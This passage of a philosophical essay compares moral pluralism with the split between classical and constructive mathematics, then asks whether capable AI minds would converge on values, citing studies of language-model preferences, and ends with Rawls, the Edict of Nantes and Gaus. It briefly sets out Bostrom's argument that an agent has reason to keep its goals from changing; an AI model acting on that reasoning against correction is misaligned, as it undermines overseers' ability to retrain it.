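Brown argues that people can't consequentialize every moral theory, so calling a theory consequentialist does exclude some theories. He defines consequentialism as broadly as he can, counting any theory on which an act is right if and only if it maximizes the good. He then splits this definition into three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance, and finds moral theories that violate each.

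Agent neutrality requires one ranking for everybody. The two variants of Footbridge are a problem for it, because the ranking that forbids you to push isn't the one a bystander would use to compare one killing with five. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes this limit, arguing that an agent-neutral theory can include duties like the one not to push if it assesses outcomes from a first-person point of view.

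Dilemmas are harder for a consequentialist to accommodate. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which an agent does something morally wrong whatever she chooses. But if there are finitely many options and they are completely ranked, at least one is best, and a consequentialist has to count it as right. So nobody can consequentialize a theory that allows genuine dilemmas.

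A ranking also has to stay the same from one choice to another, and dominance must ensure this because the other two conditions don't. Suppose that, under some theory, you needn't lose both arms to save a stranger, but if you accept that loss and could save two strangers, you must save both. When you can save only one, doing nothing and saving one are both right, so they tie for best. When you could also save two, doing nothing is still right but saving only one is wrong, so doing nothing ranks higher. No single ranking fits both choices unless the description of each outcome includes what else you could have done.

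### Do the reasons survive?

Even where consequentializing works, it preserves only a theory's verdicts. Brown compares the result to a painter who is hired to paint your red house blue and instead builds a blue replica next to it. Your house is still red, and likewise a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts as Kantian ethics is still a different theory. Brown suggests that the consequentializer could use "the good" as a technical term for whatever we ought to maximize. Kantian ethics would then already be about maximizing the good, by definition. But this works only because Brown charitably defines consequentialism as a claim about which acts are right, not why they are right.

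The translation does change the reasons. A Kantian refuses to push because the man is not a tool, and a contractualist refuses because the man could reasonably object. In the consequentialized version, you refuse because a killing would make the world worse. Muñoz distinguishes reasons that depend on results from reasons that respond to something already settled, such as a right or a promise. The translation replaces reasons of the second kind with reasons that depend on results.

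Muñoz thinks it also undermines the consequentialist's own reasons. He says people find consequentialism compelling because they see acting as only producing outcomes, so that only a bad outcome could make an act wrong, and killing and letting die do not differ in themselves. Someone who counts a killing as bad in itself, even though it leaves four more people alive, has abandoned the view that made consequentialism attractive. They also cannot explain the badness by saying that the act is wrong or violates the man's rights, because consequentialists are supposed to explain wrongness by badness.

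Douglas Portmore, a leading consequentializer, counts the act itself among the things an agent brings about. He can therefore still say that acting is producing outcomes, but the claim loses most of its force, because a Kantian who respects someone's rights also brings it about that she respects them.

The negative translation changes meanings too, as Heyting complained, but it gives constructivists statements they can prove from principles they already accept. A traditional consequentialist who consequentializes the duty not to push gets a verdict that follows only from a ranking they have no reason to adopt. They learn how someone who refuses to push would have to rank outcomes, which may help them understand a Kantian, but they would still push. Consequentializing is more like constructive reverse mathematics, which identifies a missing principle without giving anyone a reason to accept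 it.

### Is there a moral version of Bishop's mathematics?

Any group of theories, including moral frameworks, has a common core in the sense of the set of claims they all accept, and each theory consists of that set plus whatever else it contains. Bishop's mathematics is a useful core because it contains a version of most of analysis and has its own rules of proof, so people can work in it without first asking what a classical mathematician or an intuitionist would accept.

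Some moral claims are about as secure as anything in arithmetic. Clarke-Doane (2014) writes in *Moral Epistemology* that he knows of nobody who denies that burning babies for fun is wrong, except error theorists, who think moral claims in general rest on a mistake. He compares this claim to 1 + 1 = 2, which is consistent even with the views of Edward Nelson, a mathematician who rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. Claims this secure are compatible with almost any theory, so they don't help anyone choose between theories.

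A duty to help others would make a richer core. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011) describes a simple form of consequentialism with only one duty, unlimited beneficence. Kantians and contractualists generally accept some duty to help, alongside other duties. So one could start from the principle that, other things being equal, we ought to save lives when we can. Adding that only results matter leads to consequentialism, and adding that we must never use a person merely as a means leads towards Kantian ethics. The two additions conflict in Footbridge, much as excluded middle conflicts with Brouwer's continuity principle.

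This resembles Bishop's mathematics except for the words "other things being equal", which make a large difference. A theorem in Bishop's book stays proved whatever anyone adds, whereas the duty to save lives supports pushing only until someone adds a principle that outweighs it. The core doesn't determine whether any principle does. A consequentialist will say that other things are equal on the footbridge, and a Kantian will disagree.

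Franklin (2021), in *‘Let no-one ignorant of geometry…’*, suggests another starting point, the equality of persons. He compares John Rawls to Archimedes, who derived the law of the lever from the principle that equal weights at equal distances balance. Rawls tried to derive principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they were all in the same position and none knew what place in society they would have. This shows how much one symmetry principle can yield, but not every moral framework includes the equality of persons. Franklin notes that ancient Greek ethicists were barely aware of it, and that the utilitarian Peter Singer starts instead from the equality of interests, so that an animal's pain counts as much as an equal human pain.

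The frameworks probably agree about most everyday acts, though for different reasons. Hardly anyone needs a theory to know that they should pull a drowning child out of a pond. This agreement matters in practice, but it doesn't extend to the cases people argue about. Bishop could often prove an approximate version of a disputed theorem, such as that a function has a point where its value is within ε of zero. Somebody who must either push a man or leave him alone has no comparable option between the two.

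### Pluralism leaves the question of what to do

Mathematicians can prove a theorem classically and then prove a variant of it constructively, and both proofs can appear in the same book, but nobody can both perform an act and omit it. Justin Clarke-Doane, a pluralist about both mathematics and morality, thinks this is the main difference between them.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, thinks that we can treat a dispute over the axiom of choice as we treat one over Euclid's parallel postulate, by which exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. The postulate holds in Euclid's geometry and fails in others, and pure mathematicians no longer argue about which geometry is right. Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), he extends the view to logic. Nobody denies that some conclusions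 follow classically and others intuitionistically, so he thinks the open questions are which relation we mean by "follows" and which we should use when we reason.

He then supposes that moral reality is just as plentiful:

1. Suppose that we ought not to kill one person to save five.
2. There is also a rival property, call it ought*, which people could use just as well to praise, blame and guide conduct. By this standard, we ought* to kill the one.
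3. Both claims are true, because they are about different properties.
4. Someone who knows both truths still has to decide whether to do what they ought or what they ought* to do.

Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument. Learning that both theories are true of something ends a dispute in geometry, but it doesn't settle what to do on the footbridge. He concludes that no fact, not even a moral one, settles what to do. The philosopher Sarah McGrath objected that there may be no rival properties such as ought*. Clarke-Doane replied that the question would remain even without them, since one could still ask whether to be guided by moral properties at all.

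Jonas (2019) argues in *Mathematical and moral disagreement* that pluralism lets mathematical realists, who think mathematical claims are objectively true, explain deep disagreement without accusing anyone of a mistake. Two set theorists who disagree about an axiom may each be describing a different part of mathematical reality. Moral realists, she argues, can't explain moral disagreement this way. Suppose Peter thinks death is the right punishment for murdering people for pleasure, and Mary thinks life imprisonment is. Realists can't say that each is right in a different "moral universe". If a moral universe is the set of norms of some culture, then moral truth depends on people's attitudes, which realists deny. If it is a complete and consistent set of moral facts, then realists hold that only one such set is correct.

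The last step comes close to assuming what Jonas wants to prove. Clarke-Doane can grant that "we ought to push" has only one truth value and still add his rival property. Jonas has a better argument, based on intended structures. When mathematicians do arithmetic, they have in mind a particular structure, the natural numbers, and Jonas thinks a realist can't be a pluralist about claims concerning it. She locates mathematicians' deep disagreements outside such structures. Moral disagreements, by contrast, are all about the actual world and what we do in it.

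This fits set theory better than it fits Brouwer and Hilbert. They disagreed about excluded middle even for statements about the natural numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and the natural numbers are an intended structure. By Jonas's standard, then, pluralism can't reconcile their views. Yet intuitionists and classical mathematicians have coexisted peacefully since the 1930s. If Jonas is right about ethics, moral frameworks can't all be correct, but the people who hold them may still be able to coexist.

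Franklin rejects pluralism in both fields. He thinks Clarke-Doane compares higher set theory with individual decisions, when he should compare arithmetic with claims about value. In the eighteenth century, the people of Königsberg noticed that they could not take a walk that crossed each of their town's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved why. Every visit to a piece of land along the way uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, but each of the town's four pieces of land had an odd number of bridges. No choice of axioms for set theory would have made such a walk possible. Franklin thinks the equal worth of persons is a fact of the same kind, and that it limits what we can rightly do as Euler's theorem limits where we can walk.

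Even if Franklin is right about value, people on the footbridge would still disagree about whether to push, though they can agree that all six people have equal worth and that every death is terrible. He admits that there is a logical gap between something's value and a decision about it, and the frameworks disagree mainly about how to get from one to the other.

### Whose choice is it?

Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, thinks that Clarke-Doane hasn't yet stated a real challenge, because anyone can invent rival properties. We could define ought+ to be just like ought, except that it never applies to helping someone across the street on a Thursday, but nobody deciding what to do needs to worry about ought+. Eklund therefore asks us to imagine a community whose word "ought" (call it ought*) plays the same role in decisions as ours, by the conventions of their language, but applies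 to different acts. If we ask whether to be guided by our concept or theirs, we ought to use ours and they ought* to use theirs, and there seems to be no neutral word in which to ask who is right.

Eklund mentions one reply, that two words with the same role in decisions must pick out the same acts. Similarly, the classical and intuitionist negations become equivalent once both obey the same rules without restriction. But those rules are exact, and it's much less clear that a word's role in guiding decisions fixes its meaning so precisely.

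Eklund also asks what follows from the fact that we can do only one thing. It shows that anyone who deliberates must arrive at a single answer, but not that this answer is the only correct one or that different people must arrive at the same one. This is the most important point in the debate for coexistence. A Kantian on one footbridge and a consequentialist on another can each act on their own view, and they have to settle on one answer only if they are responsible for the same bridge.

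Both mathematics and morality include choices of each kind.

| | Each side can go its own way | The sides must settle on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Which proofs to accept, which theorems to look for | Who edits a journal, what first-year students learn, who gets a post |
| Morality | How to spend a free evening, which career to follow | Whether to push the man, whom a hospital treats first, what counts as murder in law |

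So the contrast isn't absolute, but the two rows differ in what people have to share. Mathematicians share institutions, which they can often divide by founding another journal, offering a second course or copying a software library. Even when they can't, as with a university post, the losing side can still prove theorems by its own standard. In morality, people often disagree about the very act they must settle on, and they may not be able to undo it.

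People also disagree about which moral choices are private. A constructivist may think a colleague's classical proof fails to establish its conclusion, but the proof doesn't injure anyone. Many people consider what someone eats for dinner a private matter, while Singer's principle implies that it isn't, because an animal may have suffered for it and that suffering counts equally. A consequentialist who accepts a duty of unlimited beneficence can also find fault with how other people spend a free evening, although finding fault is different from having a reason to interfere.

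Premise 3 is therefore weakest where the analogy most depends on it. In some moral disagreements, as in those between mathematicians, each side can act on its own view without doing anything to anyone else. But many moral rules, including those about killing, exist to govern what people do to others.

### Disputes in which neither side seems at fault

Intuitionistic logic might help some of these disputants live together, even if they must still make their own choices. The British philosopher Crispin Wright has applied it to disputes in which neither party seems to be at fault. For example, Ann might believe that an act is wrong while Ben believes that it isn't.

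1. Assume that neither of them is mistaken.
2. If the act were wrong, Ben would be mistaken, which contradicts step 1. So the act isn't wrong.
3. But then Ann is mistaken, which also contradicts step 1.
4. So it is not the case that neither of them is mistaken.

Constructivists accept all four steps. A classical logician then concludes that either Ann or Ben is mistaken. A constructivist can't conclude this without a way to tell which, because the steps show only that it is not the case that neither is mistaken, which is how the negative translation renders the classical "or". Ann and Ben therefore can't say that they are both right, but they don't have to say that one of them is wrong.

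Eklund reports that Wright holds a related view about vague words. In a borderline case, Wright thinks, one person may permissibly judge a sentence true and another may permissibly judge it false, even if both know all the facts. This view suits questions such as exactly how much a comfortable person must give to strangers to count as generous. It suits Footbridge less well, because the Kantian and the consequentialist each think they have a decisive argument, and neither regards the case as borderline. Ann and Ben could also stop accusing each other of a mistake, but if they were on the bridge together, they would still have to decide whether to push.

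## Would more capable minds converge instead of coexisting?

They might, but greater ability alone would probably not be enough. If very capable minds all came to hold the same moral framework, they would have no rivals to coexist with. The main argument that this would happen runs:

1. There are moral truths, and reasoning can find them.
2. Better reasoners find more of them.
3. Finding a moral truth moves the finder to act on it.
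4. So sufficiently capable reasoners will come to share one moral view and act on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, once based a plan on a similar idea. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalls that a philosophical blunder at sixteen made him think he only needed to build a powerful self-improving system and "wave it cheerily on its way". He doesn't say what the blunder was, but the plan makes sense if such a system would discover what is right and then do it.

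Clarke-Doane's pluralism casts doubt on the argument that more capable minds would converge. If he is right, minds that knew every moral truth would know the truths about both ought and ought*, but would still have to choose which to follow.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the argument's conclusion. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal.

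The simplest way to defend the thesis is to deny step 3. David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, so a machine could know that it ought to stop counting sand and keep counting anyway. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

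He also considers the possibility that moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, but replies that understanding them might take some faculty other than skill at finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain normally except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so always chooses great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

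Much therefore depends on what "capable" means. If it includes responding correctly to moral reasons, capable minds will agree about morality almost by definition, but a machine's success in mathematics or engineering wouldn't show whether it was capable in this sense. If "capable" just means good at achieving goals, we can measure capability, but it has no obvious connection with step 3.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how common they would be. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Even if they could, nearly all the minds people actually build might end up with similar morals, if only because people build them in similar ways.

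Bostrom does give a reason to expect differences to last. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it usually has a reason to keep them from changing. A machine that wanted only to minimize suffering would have a reason to avoid becoming a Kantian, and greater intelligence would help it avoid that. But a machine whose final goal was to do whatever is right would have a reason to change its view whenever it met a better argument. Whether minds converge may therefore depend more on the goals they start with than on how capable they become.

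### What does the mathematical case add?

The dispute between Brouwer and Hilbert tests step 2 under conditions that favour agreement. Mathematicians have clearer standards of proof than moral philosophers do, and someone who accepts a proof needs no further motive to accept the theorem. Both men were among the most able mathematicians of their time. Yet Brouwer never accepted excluded middle for infinite collections, and Hilbert never gave it up.

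Their disagreement didn't come from a mistake in anyone's proof, and Gödel's theorems didn't change either side's position. So neither ability nor a major discovery that both sides could check brought agreement.

A defender of the convergence argument can answer that even the best mathematicians are far less capable than the minds that could exist. Bostrom describes human minds as a tight cluster within the space of all possible minds. If so, Brouwer and Hilbert disagreed despite having very similar minds, and machines with less in common might start with much larger disagreements.

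The defender can also point out how much the two sides agreed on. Good reasoners come to agree on claims of the form "if these principles hold, so does this theorem", which gives the convergence argument some support. Such agreement can sometimes eliminate a view, as Russell's paradox eliminated the informal set theory of its day. But because of the negative translation, constructivists can't expect to eliminate classical arithmetic this way without losing their own.

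Moral reasoners can reach the same kind of agreement. A Kantian and a consequentialist can agree that you should push the man off the footbridge if only results matter, and that you shouldn't if nobody may ever use a person merely as a means. Both can reason perfectly and still act differently, because they can agree on what each principle implies without agreeing on which one to follow.

Nearly all mathematicians now use excluded middle, so they may have converged. This supports step 2 only if they use it because they reasoned well, and they had other reasons to use it. Classical mathematicians had trained most of them, and their own work relied on classical theorems. It is also unclear whether the abler mathematicians chose the classical side. Brouwer and Bishop were hardly weaker than their critics, and Weyl joined Brouwer before withdrawing from the debate. Even a large majority leaves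 a minority, and the two groups must either coexist or fight.

A final objection is that Brouwer and Hilbert disagreed about aims and standards more than about facts. If so, their dispute doesn't count against step 2, because there was no undiscovered truth for better reasoners to find. But this objection weakens the convergence argument more than it helps, because moral frameworks are themselves standards. If ability didn't settle a dispute about standards in mathematics, it's unclear why it would in morality. A moral realist will say that one moral standard is correct as a matter of fact, but that only restates step 1, which the history of mathematics doesn't support.

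### What would people want if they knew more?

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He called this our coherent extrapolated volition. The proposal doesn't assume that there are moral truths to find. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Working out what Fred would want after decades of learning and reflection is the same kind of task, but much harder.

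Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when someone extrapolates a person's wishes:

- **Spread.** The result may be unpredictable, because the person could develop in several directions.
- **Muddle.** The person's wishes may contradict one another.
- **Distance.** The result may be so far from the person's present views that they would find it hard to understand.

People's extrapolated wishes "cohere" when many strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. A strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Where people's wishes diverge, it should leave their options open. If the whole result is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

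The proposal needs some convergence to achieve anything, but Yudkowsky tried to make it safe if convergence failed. He did not expect reasoning to lead everyone to one moral theory, and thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory exists. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because he had confused a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a good world to live in.

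Yudkowsky also worried about partial convergence, which could put a minority in more danger by unifying the majority. If 80% of humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, the larger group might vote to disenfranchise the smaller. He called this "a real possibility". He refused to prevent it by writing a list of rights into the AI, because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. He thought the programmers could at most appoint a judge to look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to switch the AI off.

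The mathematicians' example suggests that more capable minds might coexist without agreeing. Heyting knew both kinds of mathematics well and saw how both programmes turned out, but he didn't change sides, and he stopped asking others to. Someone extrapolating from the two camps of the 1920s would have had at least as much reason to predict a truce as agreement.

Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up together also makes it harder to treat their agreement as a sign of truth. They influence one another, and might end up with the same wishes for that reason alone. Agreement among AI models raises the same problem, since developers train them on much of the same text.

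### Do AI models' preferences grow more alike?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences become more similar as the models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best predicted the model's answers by the formula

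> probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability, which is 50% when there is no gap and rises towards 100% as the gap grows.

Each model then had a list of 500 utilities. The researchers compared pairs of lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and models with neighbouring scores differed less from each other at higher scores. They show this in charts and don't give a single overall number.

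Some of this convergence could happen without the models' values getting any closer. Suppose two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8, but half the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise. The measured correlation will be about 0.4. If noise falls to 5% of the variation, the measured correlation rises to 0.76. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models answer more consistently, so part of the convergence may just result from less noise.

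However, noise may not be the whole explanation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the most capable closed models have similar value profiches across model families, while weaker models scatter across three types. Yet the weaker models' internal dispersion was slightly lower on average (0.110 against 0.159). The paper attributes their scatter partly to limited capability and partly to less thorough alignment (the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour). Less capable models also tend to be less thoroughly aligned, so the comparison can't show that capability alone makes values similar.

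*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to moral dilemmas with human answers. Making a model ten times larger reduced its distance from human judgments by about 21%. At that rate, making it a thousand times larger would only halve the distance. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones. We would expect this if step 2 is true and human judgments are roughly correct, but models would also come closer if they were only getting better at imitating people. The paper leaves open whether larger models are approaching a shared set of values or only becoming more consistent.

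In a 2026 follow-up, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues used a similar method to find how models rank people, companies and countries. They asked models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 questions like which of two countries the model trusts more to be a force for good. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of 105 models, the dashboard shows that models rank the world "nearly identically".

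Other tests found exceptions. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes asking 20 models to choose a favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. Nearly all chose Gandhi, but two Grok models always chose Elon Musk, whose company made them. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026), a small exploratory test, found that models had surprisingly similar preferences about the long-term future but disagreed more sharply about human authority and how to enforce a pause in AI development. People and AI systems might have to agree on a single answer to each of these last two questions.

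### Are these preferences stable, and are they moral views?

The most detailed criticism comes from Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without a writing task. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes.

The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It didn't do so for any region when writing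 a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most sensitive to context of the five models, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but we would not expect this result if greater capability made a model's views more settled. The models' agreement with themselves, like the agreement among moral frameworks, is firm on easy comparisons, such as nuclear war against a small debt, and weaker on how to weigh one life against another.

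None of these rankings is a moral framework, either. Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world a model would prefer. A Kantian and a consequentialist can both prefer a world where one person dies to one where five do, and still disagree about whether to push a man off a footbridge to save the five. Two models could therefore assign the same utilities to outcomes but follow different rules about how they may bring them about.

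Evidence is also mixed on whether models act on their preferences, which is the closest these experiments come to step 3. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their own highest utility more than 60% of the time. However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a consistent gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, though it did not test the latest frontier models.

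### Why shared training data weakens the evidence

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' utilities converge because developers train the models on overlapping data. If so, the models' agreement is weak evidence of what independent minds would conclude.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the independence of the models matters. Suppose five models answer a moral question with two possible answers. If reasoning leads to moral truth, each has a 90% chance of finding the right answer. If it doesn't, each answer is a coin toss. When the models are independent, the chance that all five agree is about 59% in the first case and 6% in the second. Agreement is more than nine times as likely if reasoning leads to truth, so it is good evidence that reasoning does. But if all five repeat an answer from the same texts, they will agree in both cases, and their agreement is no evidence.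 If there is a 20% chance that they are independent and an 80% chance that they are repeating the same texts, agreement is still only weak evidence, because it is about 1.13 times as likely if reasoning leads to truth.

The choice of training texts affects the values a model expresses. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*, The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to 25 models. Nearly all gave progressive and secular answers. The notable exception was Talkie, whose developers had trained it only on texts from before 1931, and which gave much more conservative answers. But people wrote Talkie's texts too, so we can't learn from it how a mind with no human teachers would judge.

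After this first stage of training, developers adjust a model's values. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) explains that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character. Similarities and differences between the values of two companies' models may therefore reflect what each company wanted.

Agreement among mathematicians is weaker evidence than their numbers suggest, because most of them learned classical analysis as students, and a shared education pushes people towards the same view. Shared education can't explain why two people with much the same training still disagree, as Brouwer and Hilbert did, so it doesn't weaken their disagreement as evidence.

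## What would make a plurality of moral frameworks stable?

A plurality of moral frameworks would be stable if each side would leave the others in peace even when it was strong enough to defeat them. Mathematicians have managed this for decades without much effort, because the classical majority had almost nothing to gain by driving constructivists out. People who disagree about killing, or about whose suffering counts, may think they have much to gain by defeating the other side. If very capable minds don't converge on one framework, something other than low stakes will have to keep the peace between them.

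### Treaties and shared principles

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposing aims. The states choose terms that neither would gain by breaking, and each keeps the treaty for that reason. But each is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense, and may do so if circumstances change. In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, people with opposing religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons.

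Rawls gives an example with three groups. Religious believers support freedom of conscience because their faith teaches toleration. Followers of Kant or John Stuart Mill support it because they value autonomy or individuality. A third group has no wider doctrine but thinks that political values such as justice normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls calls the principles these groups share "theorems, as it were". Classical mathematicians and intuitionists similarly share the theorems in Bishop's book. They can also accept the same proofs, whereas Rawls's citizens need to agree only on the conclusions.

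Rawls tells the two kinds of peace apart by asking what a group would do if it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, it would go on supporting the shared principles. The Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century would not have done so, because both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. If they accepted toleration, it was only until one side became strong enough to end it.

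Rawls doubts that utilitarians would pass this test. They want to maximize total or average welfare, and restricting some people's liberties might be the best way to do that. He hopes they could still support the shared principles as a means to the greatest welfare.

### How the Edict of Nantes failed

Rawls later suggested that a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus, as people who had accepted toleration to end a war came to value it for its own sake. Dees (1999), in *Establishing Toleration*, thinks this is too optimistic and uses France as his main example.

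In 1598 Henri IV issued the Edict of Nantes, ending nearly four decades of war between Catholics and Huguenots (French Protestants). It let the Huguenots worship in most places where they were already established and keep armed garrisons in key cities at the Crown's expense. Both sides preferred this to war, but neither gave up hope of winning the whole country for its faith, and many on each side thought their own salvation depended on it.

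The two sides never trusted each other, but they more or less trusted Henri to punish whoever broke the peace. In 1610 a Catholic fanatic assassinated him, and his Catholic widow became regent. The Huguenots came to believe that the government would no longer punish Catholics who attacked them. Dees ranks nine possible outcomes for each side, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and four of them show what changed.

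| Outcome | Catholics, 1600 | Huguenots, 1600 | Catholics, 1615, as the Huguenots saw it | Huguenots, 1615 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the truce | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Only the Catholics attack | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Only the Huguenots attack | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Both fight | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In 1600 the Catholics and the Huguenots each did better by keeping the truce, whatever the other side did. In 1615 the Huguenots still liked the truce best, but they thought the Catholics would do better by attacking, whatever the Huguenots did. They expected a war, so they preferred to fight rather than wait. Many joined an aristocratic revolt, and in the 1620s they launched a full rebellion, in which they lost their garrisons. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism.

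Dees also explains why the truce never deepened. Each side ranked a France where everyone valued toleration for its own sake only third, below the truce, because the truce let it keep working for victory. Better guarantees couldn't have produced genuine toleration, because neither side wanted it. Dees concludes that they needed a "conversion", a change of values that argument alone doesn't bring about. The change could have been modest, since Catholics and Huguenots could have kept trying to win everyone over as long as they used only persuasion, as Bishop did with classical mathematicians.

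### Why a shift in power can end a truce

A simple model shows how power matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from any of these writers. Let h be the harm that one side sees in the other's conduct, q its chance of winning a conflict, and c the cost of the conflict. The side attacks when

> q × h > c.

Let h = 10 and c = 6. If the side has an even chance of winning, q × h is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6, so it keeps the peace. If its chance rises to 0.9, even with no change in anyone's values or conduct, q × h is 9 and it attacks.

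The tipping point is q = c/h, here 0.6. If both sides have the same h and c, and one of them must win, peace holds only while each side's chance of winning is between 40% and 60%. A new technology could end the peace by giving one side an advantage, or just by lowering c. If c fell to 4, two evenly matched sides would both attack.

If h is less than c, though, a side won't attack even when it is certain to win. Classical mathematicians are in this position, since they see hardly any harm in a constructive proof. An overlapping consensus leads to the same result by raising c. A Catholic who believes that faith must be free may still think heresy does great harm, but thinks it wrong to stop it by force. If this conviction adds 5 to the cost of attacking, c rises to 11, and no chance of winning is high enough to justify an attack. This moral cost stays the same as a side gets stronger, even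 though the cost of soldiers may fall.

The model leaves out fear. The Huguenots were the weaker side, so by this rule they should have kept the peace, but they fought because they expected an attack. A truce can therefore break down as soon as one side believes the other will no longer keep it.

### Should people settle for a truce?

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray argues that the liberal state began as a search for a modus vivendi, and that liberals have since combined this with a search for the best way of life for everyone. He wants to keep only the search for peace. According to a Hoover Institution review, he bases this on value pluralism, the view that there are many human goods and that some of them cannot be compared. For example, a monk's life and an explorer's life might both be good, with neither better than the other and the two not equally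 good. If so, people who know all the facts and reason perfectly can still live in very different ways, and no regime is ideal for all of them. Gray counts Rawls among the philosophers looking for a single ideal regime.

Gray asks less of people than Rawls does, because he doesn't require them to share any principles of justice. But Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, objects that members of a warrior nation might rather dominate others, or die fighting, than coexist. He adds that even moderate groups will disagree about what coexistence means, since one group may see as interference what another sees as living in peace. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, had already argued, in response to Gray's earlier work, that any half-decent modus vivendi under modern conditions would look more liberal than Gray supposed.

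A truce may also be safer among many groups than between two. Dees quotes Voltaire's remark that if England had only two religions "they would cut each other's throats", but that it had thirty and they lived in peace. The same pattern appears in the model. If thirty equally strong groups each have a 1 in 30 chance of defeating the rest, q × h is only about 0.33, far below 6. An attack would be worthwhile only for a coalition of at least nineteen. But coalitions do form, and Dees thinks that English Protestants tolerated one another partly because they were united against Catholics.

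### Rules that everyone prefers to having none

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus looked for more agreement than a truce requires, but not for shared reasons. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he asked which moral rules people could hold one another to when they judge the rules by different values. In outline, his procedure is:

1. Each person ranks the possible rules on some matter by their own values, and also ranks having no binding rule.
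2. Nobody has reason to obey a rule that they rank below having none, so any rule that someone ranks that low drops out. So does any rule that everyone ranks below another.
3. Several rules usually remain, and people disagree about which is best. Convention settles it. Once most people follow one of these rules, everyone has reason to follow it too, because they all prefer it to having no rule.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital has too few ventilators, and that a consequentialist and a Kantian rank the options like this:

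| Rank | Consequentialist | Kantian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move ventilators to whoever would benefit most, even from patients already using them | Draw lots for free ventilators |
| 2 | Give free ventilators to those most likely to survive | Give free ventilators to those most likely to survive |
| 3 | Draw lots for free ventilators | No rule |
| 4 | No rule | Move ventilators from patients already using them |

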